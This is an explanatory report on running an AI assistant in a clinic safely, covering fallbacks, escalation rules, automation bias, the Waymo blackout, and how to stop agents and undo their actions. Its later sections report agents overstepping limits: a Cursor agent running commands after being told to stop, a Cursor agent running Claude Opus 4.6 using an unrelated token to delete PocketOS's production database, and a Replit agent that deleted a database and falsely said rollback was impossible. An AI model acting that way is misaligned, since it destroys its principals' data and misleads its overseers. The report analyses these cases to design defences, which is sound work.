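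Models can also agree on a wrong answer. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although 98.4% of the questions were answered correctly by at least one model. If a patient gets the same advice to wait from two models, the clinic should not treat the agreement as strong evidence that waiting is safe.

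Better models may make more of the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found substantially higher error correlations among accurate models, the ones a clinic would naturally choose. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1–0.3 between human forecasters.

None of these studies tested medical messages. A second model still has some value, because Chen found that combining different models worked better than combining several answers from one model of similar quality.

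### Preparing a substitute

According to Datadog, 69% of companies already use three or more models, but they may not be able to replace one with another, because each model may do a different job and a prompt written for one may work badly with another. The clinic should send its urgent test messages to the substitute with the exact prompt it would use in an emergency. If the substitute failed on more than 1% of such messages, it would have less than a 5% chance of handling 300 in a row correctly. The clinic should repeat the test whenever it changes the prompt or either model.

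The substitute also needs a working account, a contract that covers patient data and a rate limit high enough for all the clinic's traffic. A few test messages a day would reveal an expired password or an unpaid bill, but only a trial at full volume would show whether the rate limit is high enough. Ranganathan and colleagues recommend automating failover, the switch to a working replacement, so that recovery does not depend on someone being awake.

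The clinic needs an exit plan in case it loses the provider's model permanently. *The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026) recommends putting a layer of software between the application and the model so that a deployer can replace the provider, and avoiding features that only one provider offers. The clinic should also keep its own copies of its prompts, test messages and graded replies, and decide who can order the switch. It could also run a smaller model on its own computers, which would keep working through a provider's outage but would probably give worse answers.

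### A fallback without staff

Shelby, whose paper is mainly about British financial firms, argues that "a fallback that is documented but not resourced is not a control". Companies often name human oversight as their protection against AI failure. Shelby accepts this only if there are enough staff to take over, they can still do the work without the AI, and they practise it often enough.

In one of Shelby's examples, a firm uses an AI assistant to answer customer questions and keeps a contact centre that could take over. If the firm later cuts the centre's staff because the assistant is doing well, the written plan stays the same but no longer works. In another, a firm replaces its rules for monitoring payments with a learned model and then scraps the rules, leaving it with no fallback.

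These examples are hypothetical, and Shelby offers no data on how often documented fallbacks fail. But the clinic's manual service would fail, because it has only ten people for 42 shifts of work a day. The argument is weaker for fallbacks that need few people. For example, a fixed reply with an emergency number works even when the clinic is empty, as long as someone has tested it.

The main argument against full readiness is its cost. To be able to answer every message by hand at any moment, the clinic would need 14 people on duty around the clock, or about 10,000 staff hours a month. They would do the assistant's work for only about 50 of those hours, during 3.6 hours of outage. A second supplier requires another contract, another security review and a second round of tests for every new prompt. Full readiness would be a waste of money for a writing assistant whose users can wait until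 the afternoon. Shelby also recommends only standard monitoring and change control when a component is easy to replace and no important service depends on it.

The clinic can reduce the cost by staffing only the work that cannot wait, which needs two nurses. About 25 messages an hour mention a symptom, and one nurse can answer them in 50 minutes. But if the messages arrive at random and the nurse answers them in order, the average wait is about five minutes, which is already the clinic's limit for urgent patients. A second nurse cuts the average to less than half a minute. Both nurses can do other work until an outage begins, provided they can leave it immediately.

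Everyone else would get the fixed reply, and the assistant could answer their messages when it came back. This would work for an outage of three hours but not for a withdrawal of three weeks, when 9,400 unanswered messages would pile up every day. The clinic therefore needs a tested substitute model as well as the two nurses. It can test the nurses' part by switching the assistant off for an hour on an ordinary weekday morning, with extra staff standing by.

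## When should a person take over, and can people cope?

The clinic also needs its nurses when the assistant is working normally, because it should not answer some messages alone. It has to escalate these, meaning pass them to a person with the authority to decide. If it escalates too few, some urgent patients get dangerous advice that no nurse sees, but escalating too many makes urgent patients wait behind people who never needed a nurse.

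### A rule for when to escalate

In 1970 the computer scientist C. K. Chow published a rule for when a program should decline to classify something. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) restates it for a program that chooses between two categories. If the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and a smaller amount, c, for declining, the program should answer only when its probability of being right is above 1 − c. For example, if the penalty for declining is 0.2, it should answer only when that probability is above 80%.

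This rule assumes that whoever takes over is always right, as *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) points out. Nurses make mistakes, so the clinic needs a version that allows for them. Suppose that a reply has a probability p of being a dangerous failure, that each failure costs L and each review costs c, and that the reviewer misses a share m of the failures. Sending the reply unreviewed costs p × L on average. Reviewing it first costs c, plus p × m × L for the failures that slip through. Reviewing is therefore cheaper when

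p > c / (L × (1 − m)).

At the clinic, each review takes a nurse five minutes and costs $5. Suppose a failure costs $50,000. If the nurses miss one failure in ten, the threshold for review is a 0.011% chance of failure, or about one message in 9,000. If they miss nine in ten, the threshold rises to 0.1%, or one in 1,000, because each review is less likely to catch a failure. But the clinic should first find out why the nurses miss so many failures, rather than just send them fewer messages to review.

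The clinic already has a filter that selects 180 messages a day for signs of urgency. On a day when the assistant mishandles two urgent messages, the costs and benefits of review are as follows, if nurses miss one failure in ten:

| Messages reviewed | Bad replies among them | Chance of failure per message | Cost of review | Harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 2 | 0.02% | $50,000 | $90,000 |
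| The 180 selected | 1.8 | 1% | $900 | $81,000 |
| The other 9,820 | 0.2 | 0.002% | $49,100 | $9,000 |

Without the filter, the clinic would do better to review every message than none, although this would take nurses 833 hours a day. With the filter, the clinic prevents 90% as much harm as it would by reviewing every message, for less than 2% of the cost. Reviewing the remaining messages as well would cost more than it saved.

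That conclusion depends heavily on L. If a failure costs $500,000, the threshold falls to 0.0011%, and the rule favours reviewing even the messages that the filter rejected. Nobody can calculate the value of a patient's life from the clinic's accounts, so the rule is better for ranking messages by risk than for deciding how many nurses to hire. The cost of a review can also vary from case to case, as *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) allows, because five minutes of a nurse's time are worth more when other patients are waiting.

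### When the confidence figure is wrong

To apply the rule, the clinic needs to know p for each message. It can estimate p from the assistant's confidence, but only if that confidence is well calibrated, meaning that answers given with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. Suppose the assistant gives 99.99% confidence that "a bit of tightness" is routine, but is wrong about such messages one time in 100. The message falls below the threshold, so no nurse sees it, and the clinic saves $5 but takes on an expected loss of $500.

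A rough estimate is enough when the threshold is 80%, because it only has to show which side of the threshold a case is on. A threshold of 0.011% requires a much more precise estimate. To show with 95% confidence that a group of messages fails less often than that, nurses would have to check about 27,000 of them and find no failures.

Language models may not report their confidence finely enough either. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2024) reports that several models, when prompted for their confidence, mostly gave figures between 80% and 100%, often in multiples of five. Newer models may do better, but a model that rounds to the nearest 5% cannot distinguish a risk of one in 100 from a risk of one in 9,000.

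Confidence also doesn't measure whether the next decision-maker would do any better. A nurse who reads "I feel a bit off" has no more information than the assistant had. Escalating that message helps only if she can phone the patient and ask questions.

The clinic should therefore not rely on the assistant's confidence alone to decide which cases go to a nurse. It can also escalate on events that software can check, such as a term from the symptom list, a request to speak to a person or a second message from the same patient within an hour. The clinic can then use confidence to add cases to the nurses' queue, but never to remove them.

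AI agents face the same decision when they are unsure what a user wants. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that on the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as users interrupted it. This is encouraging, but it doesn't measure how often Claude Code should have asked but carried on.

### Two nurses and 180 messages

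Suppose the 180 selected messages arrive over a ten-hour day and two nurses each take an average of five minutes per message. Together, the nurses can handle 24 messages an hour and receive 18, so they seem to have plenty of time.

But messages don't arrive at even intervals, and some take much longer to handle than others. If both vary at random, both nurses will be busy for 64% of new messages, and those messages will wait ten minutes on average. The average wait for all messages is about 6 minutes, which exceeds the clinic's limit for urgent patients. About 39% of messages wait longer than five minutes. A third nurse would reduce the average wait to 47 seconds and that share to about 5%.

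Suppose escalations double to 36 an hour. The two nurses still handle 24, so the backlog grows by 12 an hour. After three hours, 36 messages are waiting, and a new one waits 90 minutes. If arrivals then return to 18 an hour, the backlog shrinks by only six messages an hour, so the nurses need another six hours to clear it.

The clinic can protect urgent patients by answering messages in order of urgency instead of arrival. With two nurses, the nine urgent messages would then wait less than two minutes on average, and less than three even if the volume doubled. However, an urgent message that the software ranked as minor would wait longer than before, behind higher-ranked messages that arrived later. Nurses should therefore also look at any message that has waited more than a few minutes, whatever its rank.

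Escalations often surge because something has gone wrong. A fault that lowers the assistant's confidence raises the demand for nurses just when patients most need them. Waymo, the robotaxi company, faced this kind of surge during a blackout in San Francisco.

### The Waymo blackout of December 2025

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the utility's customers there, according to Fortune. Traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but they sometimes send a request to a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go, and wait for the answer. The worker gives advice but does not steer the car.

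Waymo (2026) gave a timeline in a filing to California's utilities regulator. Its cars detected some dark traffic signals as early as noon and had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 pm, requests for confirmation rose well above normal and answers slowed. Some cars stood at dark junctions and added to the congestion. At about 5:55 pm, Waymo suspended its service and began to park its cars or call them back to depots. It resumed service the next day, except where the power was still out.

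Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its first detailed account, says that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 cars spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that met the regulator's definition of needing outside help. After more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself. Waymo cautioned that some stops had other causes, such as ordinary traffic.

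Waymo was slow to release these figures. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that on 9 January the company refused to tell the regulator how many cars had stalled, citing trade secrets. Waymo disclosed the number of stops three weeks later. San Francisco's county transportation authority (SFCTA) wrote in its summary of a March city hearing that "over 1500 Waymo robotaxis" had stalled. This appears to confuse stops with cars, since it is almost twice the number of Waymo cars in the area.

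The hearing produced better evidence of the harm. People had to retrieve Waymo cars by hand at least 63 times. At least three cars got in the way of emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on the way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout. City dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for emergency workers 31 times and once waited on hold for 53 minutes, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. Mayor Daniel Lurie phoned Waymo's chief executive and asked for the cars to leave the roads immediately.

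### Why the queue formed

Waymo later blamed a backlog of requests, although some experts had at first suspected that the blackout had cut the cars' mobile connection to remote staff, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Philip Koopman, the engineer who analysed the Cruise collision, told Fortune that it looked like an "operational management failure", not a software failure in the cars. In his view, Waymo could not handle so many cars needing help at once and should have suspended service as soon as the cars started having problems.

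Koopman said this before Waymo published its timeline, which puts the start of the problems at about 5 pm. Suspending service then would have gained less than an hour. But Waymo's cars had been encountering dark traffic signals since noon, and at about 3 pm the company had begun returning cars to the depot because of power cuts at its own facilities. It therefore had time to call in more remote staff or take more cars off the road before the queue formed. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the federal road safety agency, told Axios that the problem should have been obvious because "California loses power all the time".

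Waymo has not published how many remote workers were on duty that evening, and at the hearing it declined to give the ratio of remote workers to cars. Two weeks before the hearing, Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reported that about 70 were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43 cars. That is enough if cars request help rarely and independently. If 200 cars in one city requested help at once, and each answer took a minute, all 70 workers would need about three minutes to answer them, even if they ignored every other city. Some of those cars would then reach another dark signal and might request help again.

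The order in which workers answer requests also matters. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor, noted that some robotaxis were blocking others. A worker who answers requests in order of arrival may clear a car to move while the car blocking it is still waiting for an answer. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith suggested that managing the queue poorly could make delays spiral beyond what a staff shortage alone would cause.

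The queue also matters far more than the network delay that politicians have focused on. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report on seven companies by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, criticises Waymo because signals take about 250 milliseconds to travel between its cars and its workers abroad, compared with 150 within the United States. A two-minute wait for a free worker is almost 500 times as long as the 250-millisecond delay.

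Stopping in a traffic lane to wait for advice is also a poor safe state, even if it would have been the better choice after the Cruise collision. Smith has argued for years that the industry's standard should set a minimum for an acceptable stop, and that a car that just stops in a traffic lane may not deserve to be classified as fully able to handle its own failures.

### What Waymo changed

Waymo said it had introduced the confirmation requests out of caution when its fleet was small, and that they had worked in smaller outages. It can now mark a region as having a blackout, so that cars there don't need to send confirmation requests. It also added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, a way to prioritize problems, and a line of communication that stays open for large events.

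Waymo raised its threshold for escalating to a person during blackouts, when reviews are more disruptive because every waiting car blocks the road. That makes sense if the reviews rarely prevented a mistake. But all seven companies that Senator Markey's office asked, including Waymo, refused to say how often remote workers intervene, so outsiders cannot judge how much the change reduces safety.

There is also little evidence on how Waymo would cope with the next large disruption. On 4 July 2026, Waymo cars contributed to gridlock around San Francisco's fireworks. Lurie asked the state for stricter rules and cited reports that the manual overrides for emergency workers "did not work as designed", according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026). This problem differed from the confirmation requests, but city staff again had to deal with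 cars they could not easily move.

The clinic can easily copy Waymo's alert. With three nurses, who together finish a message every 100 seconds, a new message would wait more than six minutes on average once three others are waiting. On a normal day, the queue would be that long only 3% of the time. The clinic could therefore use a queue of three as the signal to call in another nurse and send every waiting patient the fixed reply with the emergency number.

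### Do people catch the mistakes?

Even a short queue doesn't help if reviewers approve whatever they see. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated suggestion despite evidence against it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms, each with a suggestion supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

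When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience graded about 80% of the mammograms correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced graded only 20% correctly, the moderately experienced 25% and the very experienced 46%.

If the clinic's nurses missed 80% of the failures, as the least experienced radiologists did, reviewing 180 messages would prevent 0.36 failures a day instead of 1.62. The reviews would still be worth their $900, but the clinic would be much less safe than its staffing plan implies. The nurses might do even worse than the radiologists, because only about 1% of the replies they see are dangerous, and after a long run of good replies they have little reason to be suspicious.

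People also need time to understand a situation before they can take over. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 people in a simulated self-driving car on a motorway to take back control when there was no emergency. The drivers took between about 2 and 26 seconds, and typically longer if they had been reading. A system designed around the average driver would therefore have given the slowest ones too little time. A nurse who joins a conversation halfway also needs time to find out what the patient and the assistant have already said.

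Over months, people may also lose the skill they need to take over. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after four Polish centres introduced it to help doctors spot growths. Doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before the introduction and in 22.4% afterwards. Because the study did not assign doctors at random, changes in patients or workload may explain part of the drop. Still, a clinic that relies on nurses as its fallback should have them answer some messages without the assistant every week.

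Approving requests can become a habit. Claude Code users approve 93% of its requests for permission to take certain actions, according to Anthropic's *Claude Code auto mode* (2026). This doesn't by itself show that users are careless, because most of the requests may deserve approval. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* found that new users let Claude Code approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have switched from checking each step to watching for problems, which works only if they notice a problem before the action takes effect.

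A reviewer can also make a correct system worse. Every company told Senator Markey's office that its cars would ignore dangerous advice from remote staff, but federal investigators found that a Waymo car had relied on incorrect information from a remote worker when it illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign out.

The clinic can estimate how many failures its nurses miss by adding invented urgent messages, each with a bad draft reply, to their queue. If the nurses miss three out of 30, the best estimate of their miss rate is 10%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 2% to 27%. The clinic should tell the nurses about these tests, use the results to improve the screens and workload, and repeat the tests when the queue is long, since tired people probably miss more.

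### What a good handover contains

A bad handover at the clinic would be an alert that says "Possible urgent message, confidence 62%". The nurse would have to open the record, read the conversation and work out what to do. A better one might read:

> A 61-year-old woman who had a heart attack in 2019 wrote to the assistant, "A bit of tightness in my chest since breakfast." At 9:02 the assistant told her to wait until Monday, and she has not replied. Someone should phone her by 9:07.

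The handover begins with the patient's own words, so that the nurse can form a view before she sees the assistant's. It includes what the assistant has already told the patient, because the nurse may have to correct it. It also gives a deadline and one clear action, with the phone number and the full conversation a click away. A confidence figure would add little and might lead the nurse to think the case can wait.

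The handover is complete only when someone accepts it. Until a nurse presses a button to take the case, the software should treat it as unassigned and, after a minute, alert a second nurse. It should tell the patient that a nurse will phone, and give the emergency number in case no one does. Once a nurse has taken the case, the assistant should stop replying so that the patient does not get two sets of advice.

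The nurse also needs the authority to act. If she has to ask the manager before overruling the assistant, cases will queue for the manager instead. Waymo's hotline had a similar failure. Emergency workers could see which cars were in the way, but they had to wait on hold for someone who could do something about them.

### When to alert the police

Sometimes the person who can act is outside the organisation. In February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people and injured about 25 in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, before taking her own life, according to police cited in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). Eight months earlier, OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account without telling the police.

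O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, described the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister. An automated system detected the account in June 2025. Human reviewers then considered whether it had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to refer it to the police. OpenAI banned the account but decided not to refer it because the company "did not identify credible and imminent planning". After the attack, OpenAI gave the police information about the account. It also discovered that the attacker had opened a second one, despite a system meant to catch banned users who return.

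The ban kept her from using that account but did not reduce the danger she posed to other people. It also meant OpenAI could no longer monitor her through that account, and the company did not connect the second account to her until police had released her name.

By the time of the letter, OpenAI had already loosened its criteria to allow for users who pose a risk without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack. Mental health and behavioural experts now help assess difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account if the company discovered it today, and promised a direct point of contact with Canadian police. The current policy, OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety*, still requires an "imminent and credible risk" to others, so referrals depend heavily on how reviewers interpret those words.

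What happened inside OpenAI is in dispute. Survivors who sued in September 2026 allege that the company made a "conscious decision" not to warn the authorities (The Straits Times, *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting*, 2026). British Columbia's lawsuit alleges that the review team recommended a referral and company leaders refused (Weichel, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*, 2026). No court has tested these claims. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss dozens of the victims' claims, arguing that the cases belong in British Columbia. It also refused to give the province the shooter's conversations, so outsiders cannot judge how strong the warning signs were.

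If the province is right, the reviewers escalated the case and the failure came from the leaders who had the authority to act. If OpenAI's account is complete, the threshold was too high, as the company's later change to its criteria suggests. Both could be true, because leaders may have applied a strict threshold to a case that worried the reviewers.

There is a serious argument for setting a high threshold for referring users to the police. According to CGTN (2026), an OpenAI spokesperson said the company wanted to protect privacy and avoid the unintended consequences of referring people too broadly. Suppose that one in 1,000 flagged accounts belonged to someone who would go on to attack others. Referring every flagged account would send the police to 999 people who would not attack anyone for every one who would. Some of the 999 would be writing fiction, and others would be in distress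 and might be less willing to seek help afterwards.

The escalation rule still favours referral even when the probability of an attack is quite low, because a mass shooting does so much harm. A referral is worthwhile unless the police could rarely prevent the attack or a mistaken visit does great harm. But the rule doesn't account for who is harmed, and mistaken referrals harm people who have done nothing wrong and have no say in the decision. A company can reduce that harm by having experts examine each case first and by sending the police only what they need to assess the danger.

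The clinic is better placed than OpenAI because it knows who its patients are and its nurses can phone them. It should still decide in advance, with legal advice, what a nurse does when a patient threatens to hurt someone. If the danger is immediate, she should be able to call the police without waiting for the manager's approval, and she should record what she knew and why she called. If she decides not to call, she should record that too, so that someone else can review the decision the same day, while there is still time to change it.

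## How can an AI agent be stopped and its actions undone?

An AI agent may complete an action before a nurse has the chance to correct it, as she could with a drafted reply. Suppose the clinic lets its assistant book appointments, charge cards and send emails, and the assistant starts sending reminders with the wrong date. Someone has to stop it and repair what it has already done, and closing the program may not do either.

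### Why ending the process may not be enough

Suppose the agent has queued 400 of these reminders on the mail server before an engineer ends its process, the running copy of the program. The mail server is a separate program, so it keeps sending. At 20 emails a minute, patients will keep receiving wrong dates for 20 minutes after the agent has stopped.

Some services are designed to keep working after the program that requested the work has closed. *Changelog #0316* (2026) from Railway, a company that hosts customers' software, announced coding tasks that a cloud agent runs in the background with no session open. Closing the editor does not stop such a task, so the user has to cancel it separately.

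Other agents may also keep running after one is stopped. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) describes chains in which a person delegates to a planning agent, which delegates to a second agent, whose tool calls a third. Ending the first agent's process does not end the others. The stopped agent's credentials, such as passwords and access tokens, also stay valid, so a restarted copy can resume its work.

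Telling the agent to stop is even less reliable. Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* cites a December 2025 case in which a user of the coding tool Cursor typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING". The agent acknowledged the instruction and then ran more commands.

### An order for stopping

The clinic's engineers could stop the agent in this order:

1. Revoke its access to the calendar, the payment service, the mail server and everything else it can change.
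2. Halt the work it has already queued, including scheduled jobs and automatic retries.
3. End its process and those of any agents it started, and make sure that no other software restarts them.
4. List everything it did, using the logs of the services it called.

Engineers should revoke the agent's access first, because an agent that still has access can refill a queue as fast as they empty it. Revoking access also stops any other agent that uses the same credentials. The mail server has its own credentials and can keep sending queued messages, so engineers should clear the queue next. They can end the agent's process last, because an agent without access can do little except run up costs. Before ending the process, they should save the agent's conversation and working data, since some of that may exist only in memory.

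Responders need to revoke every credential the agent could read, including those nobody meant it to have. They should also check that each one has stopped working, because some services accept a revoked token until it expires. Tallam proposes permissions that expire and shrink with each delegation, so that no agent has more authority than the one that instructed it. If software checks the whole chain of delegation before each action, removing a permission from an agent at the top also removes it from every agent below. Tallam has tested the core of this design, but not with live agents.

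Revoking access can interrupt a task halfway, for example after the agent has charged a patient but before it has confirmed the appointment. This is usually better than letting a faulty agent continue, as long as someone works through the list afterwards. Making the repairs also requires access, so the clinic should keep a separate account for that. The agent needs its own account too, because if it shares one with the clinic's booking website, revoking its access could shut down the website.

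### What can be undone

An action is reversible if someone can restore the earlier state. It is compensable if its effects last but a new action can offset them, as a refund offsets a charge. *Task-State Governance* (2026) gives the example of sending a cancellation message after a mistaken notification. An action is irreversible if nothing can restore or adequately offset what it changed. *Revisable by Design* (2026) traces these distinctions to the saga pattern, which Garcia-Molina and Salem described in 1987 for long database transactions. The paper also distinguishes the information an agent holds from the changes it has made in the world. For example, resetting an agent's memory can erase its record of charging a card, but does not refund the charge.

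*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for restoring an earlier state exactly. The system must have a full record of that state, whoever is restoring it must already have permission to write it back, and no outsider must have seen or acted on the change. A log that records only that a file changed does not meet the first condition.

Suppose two of the clinic's patients have the same name. One asks for a travel vaccination, and the agent carries out a five-step task for the other.

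| Step | Type of action | How to undo it | What may remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reserve a vaccination slot | Reversible | Release the slot | Someone else may have found no slot free |
| Charge $80 to the wrong patient's card | Compensable | Refund $80 | The patient is short of money until the refund arrives |
| Update the wrong patient's record | Reversible if the old version exists | Restore the old entry | A nurse may already have acted on the false one |
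| Email the wrong patient the other's travel and health details | Irreversible | Send a correction and ask the patient to delete the email | The patient has seen private information |
| Delete the original request | Irreversible unless a copy exists | Restore the copy | Without a copy, the clinic must ask the first patient again |

If someone stops the agent after the third step, the clinic can repair nearly everything. After the fourth step, the clinic has released private medical information, which is one of the losses in its hazard analysis. A check on the patient's date of birth is therefore best done before the charge, and at the latest before the email. More generally, an agent should leave irreversible steps until the end of a task, so that there is time to find mistakes in the earlier steps.

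Compensating actions run in reverse order, because later steps often depend on earlier ones. The clinic restores the request, sends the correction, restores the record, refunds the money and then releases the slot. If it released the slot first, another patient could take it while the record still showed the false booking. Because the clinic sends the correction before the refund, it should promise a refund and not claim that the money has arrived.

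*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) automates this process. When a step fails, the software retries it if the error looks temporary, then asks the model for another way to do it. If that also fails, the software works through a log of completed actions and compensates later steps before the earlier ones they depend on.

The repairs can go wrong as well. If the refund request times out, the clinic can't tell whether the payment company processed it, and sending it again could refund the patient twice. The usual remedy is to give each refund a unique number so that the payment company ignores a repeated request.

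Restoring an old copy can also erase valid changes made since. If the agent changes a record at 9:00, a nurse adds an allergy at 10:00 and an engineer restores the 8:59 version at 11:00, the allergy disappears. Waghmare and Sufi reproduced this problem with text files, where restoring the whole file erased other people's later edits. A merge kept edits to separate paragraphs and left overlapping ones for a person to resolve. They found the same problem with a database, where deleting a table that an agent had created also deleted a row that someone else had since added. The database then looked exactly as it had before the agent acted, so anyone who simply compared the two states would have judged the recovery a success.

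### The PocketOS deletion of April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. Its founder, Jer Crane, was using a Cursor agent that ran Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. By his account, the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it found mismatched login details. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage that PocketOS rented from Railway.

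The agent looked for an API token, which works like a password for software, and found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, but it also gave permission to delete storage. The agent then made a single call to Railway that deleted the volume holding the production database. Crane says this took nine seconds. The volume's backups seemed to have been deleted too, and the newest copy that PocketOS could restore was three months old.

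The next morning, people arrived to collect cars from companies that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping these companies rebuild reservations from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Customers who had joined PocketOS in the past three months were missing from the restored database, but the payment service was still billing them.

Railway then recovered the data. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* says the recovery took two days, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reproduces Crane's 27 April message announcing it. Jacobs (2026), in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*, had described three months of data as permanently lost. PocketOS presumably still had to merge the recovered database with what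 its customers had entered over the weekend, which is the clinic's allergy problem on a larger scale.

The deletion happened on Friday, 24 April 2026, the date in the AI Incident Database's *Railway API*. Crane's post is dated 25 April and places the deletion on the previous afternoon. Cyber Security News' *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026) gives "Friday, April 25, 2026", but 25 April was a Saturday.

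The often repeated "30-hour outage" is also inaccurate. It appears in Computing's article and in OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, an AI-generated entry in an incident monitor. In Crane's post, 30 hours is the time since the deletion, and Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data. PocketOS was by then running again on the old backup, so the service was down for less than 30 hours, but the recent data was missing for longer.

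Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirmed the central facts, that the agent found a long-lived token on the user's machine and that Railway's API deleted the volume immediately. Railway's dashboard would have delayed the same deletion by 48 hours. The details of the agent's task, the mismatched login and the nine seconds come from Crane. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic.

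Crane and Railway disagree on two points. Crane wrote that every Railway token gave full access, while Abdelwahab says that narrower tokens existed but that the creation process did not make the choice obvious. Crane also wrote that the backups were in the deleted volume. According to Abdelwahab, they only looked unavailable in the interface, and Railway kept separate disaster backups off-site. The recovery supports Railway's account of the backups, although Abdelwahab does not specify which copy was used. Still, a customer who can't see a backup and whose host can't confirm for 30 hours that one exists has to act as if it were gone.

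### Why the "confession" is weak evidence

After the deletion, Crane asked the agent to explain its action. The agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment, had not checked, and had "violated every principle" it was given. Crane presented this reply as an admission, and many news reports repeated it.

A language model answers such a question like any other, by producing text that fits the conversation so far. The conversation contained the rules, the deletion and a question that implied blame, so an apology listing broken rules fit well. The model might have written much the same apology if the real cause had been different. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database"* advised readers to be skeptical of details the chatbot reported about itself. Waghmare and Sufi also cite research in which models refused a request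 in words while carrying it out through their tools, so a model's text is an unreliable guide to its actions.

Investigators can check parts of the confession. A log of the agent's tool calls would show whether it had opened Railway's documentation before the deletion, though no log can confirm that it "guessed". The one rule that the agent quoted in full forbids destructive commands in Git, a program that tracks versions of files. Deleting a cloud volume is not a Git command, so the agent admitted to breaking a rule that, as written, did not cover what it did. Investigators who accepted the confession might conclude that the agent ignored adequate rules, and miss this gap in them.

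In a similar case in July 2025, an agent from the coding company Replit deleted a live database belonging to the software investor Jason Lemkin, despite his instructions to change nothing. It then told him that a rollback was impossible, but the rollback worked when he tried it. Replit responded by separating its customers' development databases from their live ones. In both cases the data survived, despite early reports that it was lost. Responders should therefore try every route to recovery before they accept anyone's word, especially the agent's, that the data is gone.

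### Defences that work before anyone notices

The stopping order would not have saved PocketOS's database, which needed protection already in place because nobody can revoke a token within nine seconds.

Narrow permissions would have prevented the deletion. A token that could only manage domains could not have deleted storage, and one limited to staging could not have reached the live database. *GoEX* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) also proposes keeping real credentials away from the model. The model writes its commands with a placeholder, and separate software supplies the key for the one service the task needs. The commands run in a container, a sealed-off environment with only the necessary files, so an agent could not find a token in an unrelated file.

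Delayed deletion lets people undo a deletion for a limited time, so the delay has to be longer than it takes someone to notice the mistake. Railway now waits 48 hours before it carries out any deletion through its API, and it delays deleting the backups too. This would have been enough for PocketOS, which noticed within minutes. But if an agent at the clinic deleted a file at five on a Friday afternoon and nobody looked for it until nine on Monday, 64 hours would have passed, and a 48-hour delay would have been too short.

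Backups need to be stored where the agent's credentials do not give access, and people need to know how to restore them. It also helps if restoring a backup does not overwrite current data. Railway's *Changelog #0306* (2026) describes a tool that restores a database to an earlier moment as a separate service, leaving the current one intact. Staff can then compare the two and keep the allergy that the nurse added at 10:00.

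With staged writes, the agent prepares its changes and a person reviews them as a batch before they take effect. Railway's dashboard already worked this way, but the agent bypassed it by calling the API directly. Railway's newer connection for agents offers only a fixed set of tools, but an agent can still use a permitted tool on the wrong target, as the clinic's agent did when it charged the wrong patient. Abdelwahab's claim that the connection makes it impossible for an agent to "go rogue" is therefore too strong.

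A person can approve each action that remains irreversible. Crane wants confirmations that an agent cannot complete alone, such as a text message to the owner, because an agent can easily type "DELETE" into a box. Approval works only if requests are rare enough for people to read them, and users of coding agents already approve almost every request.

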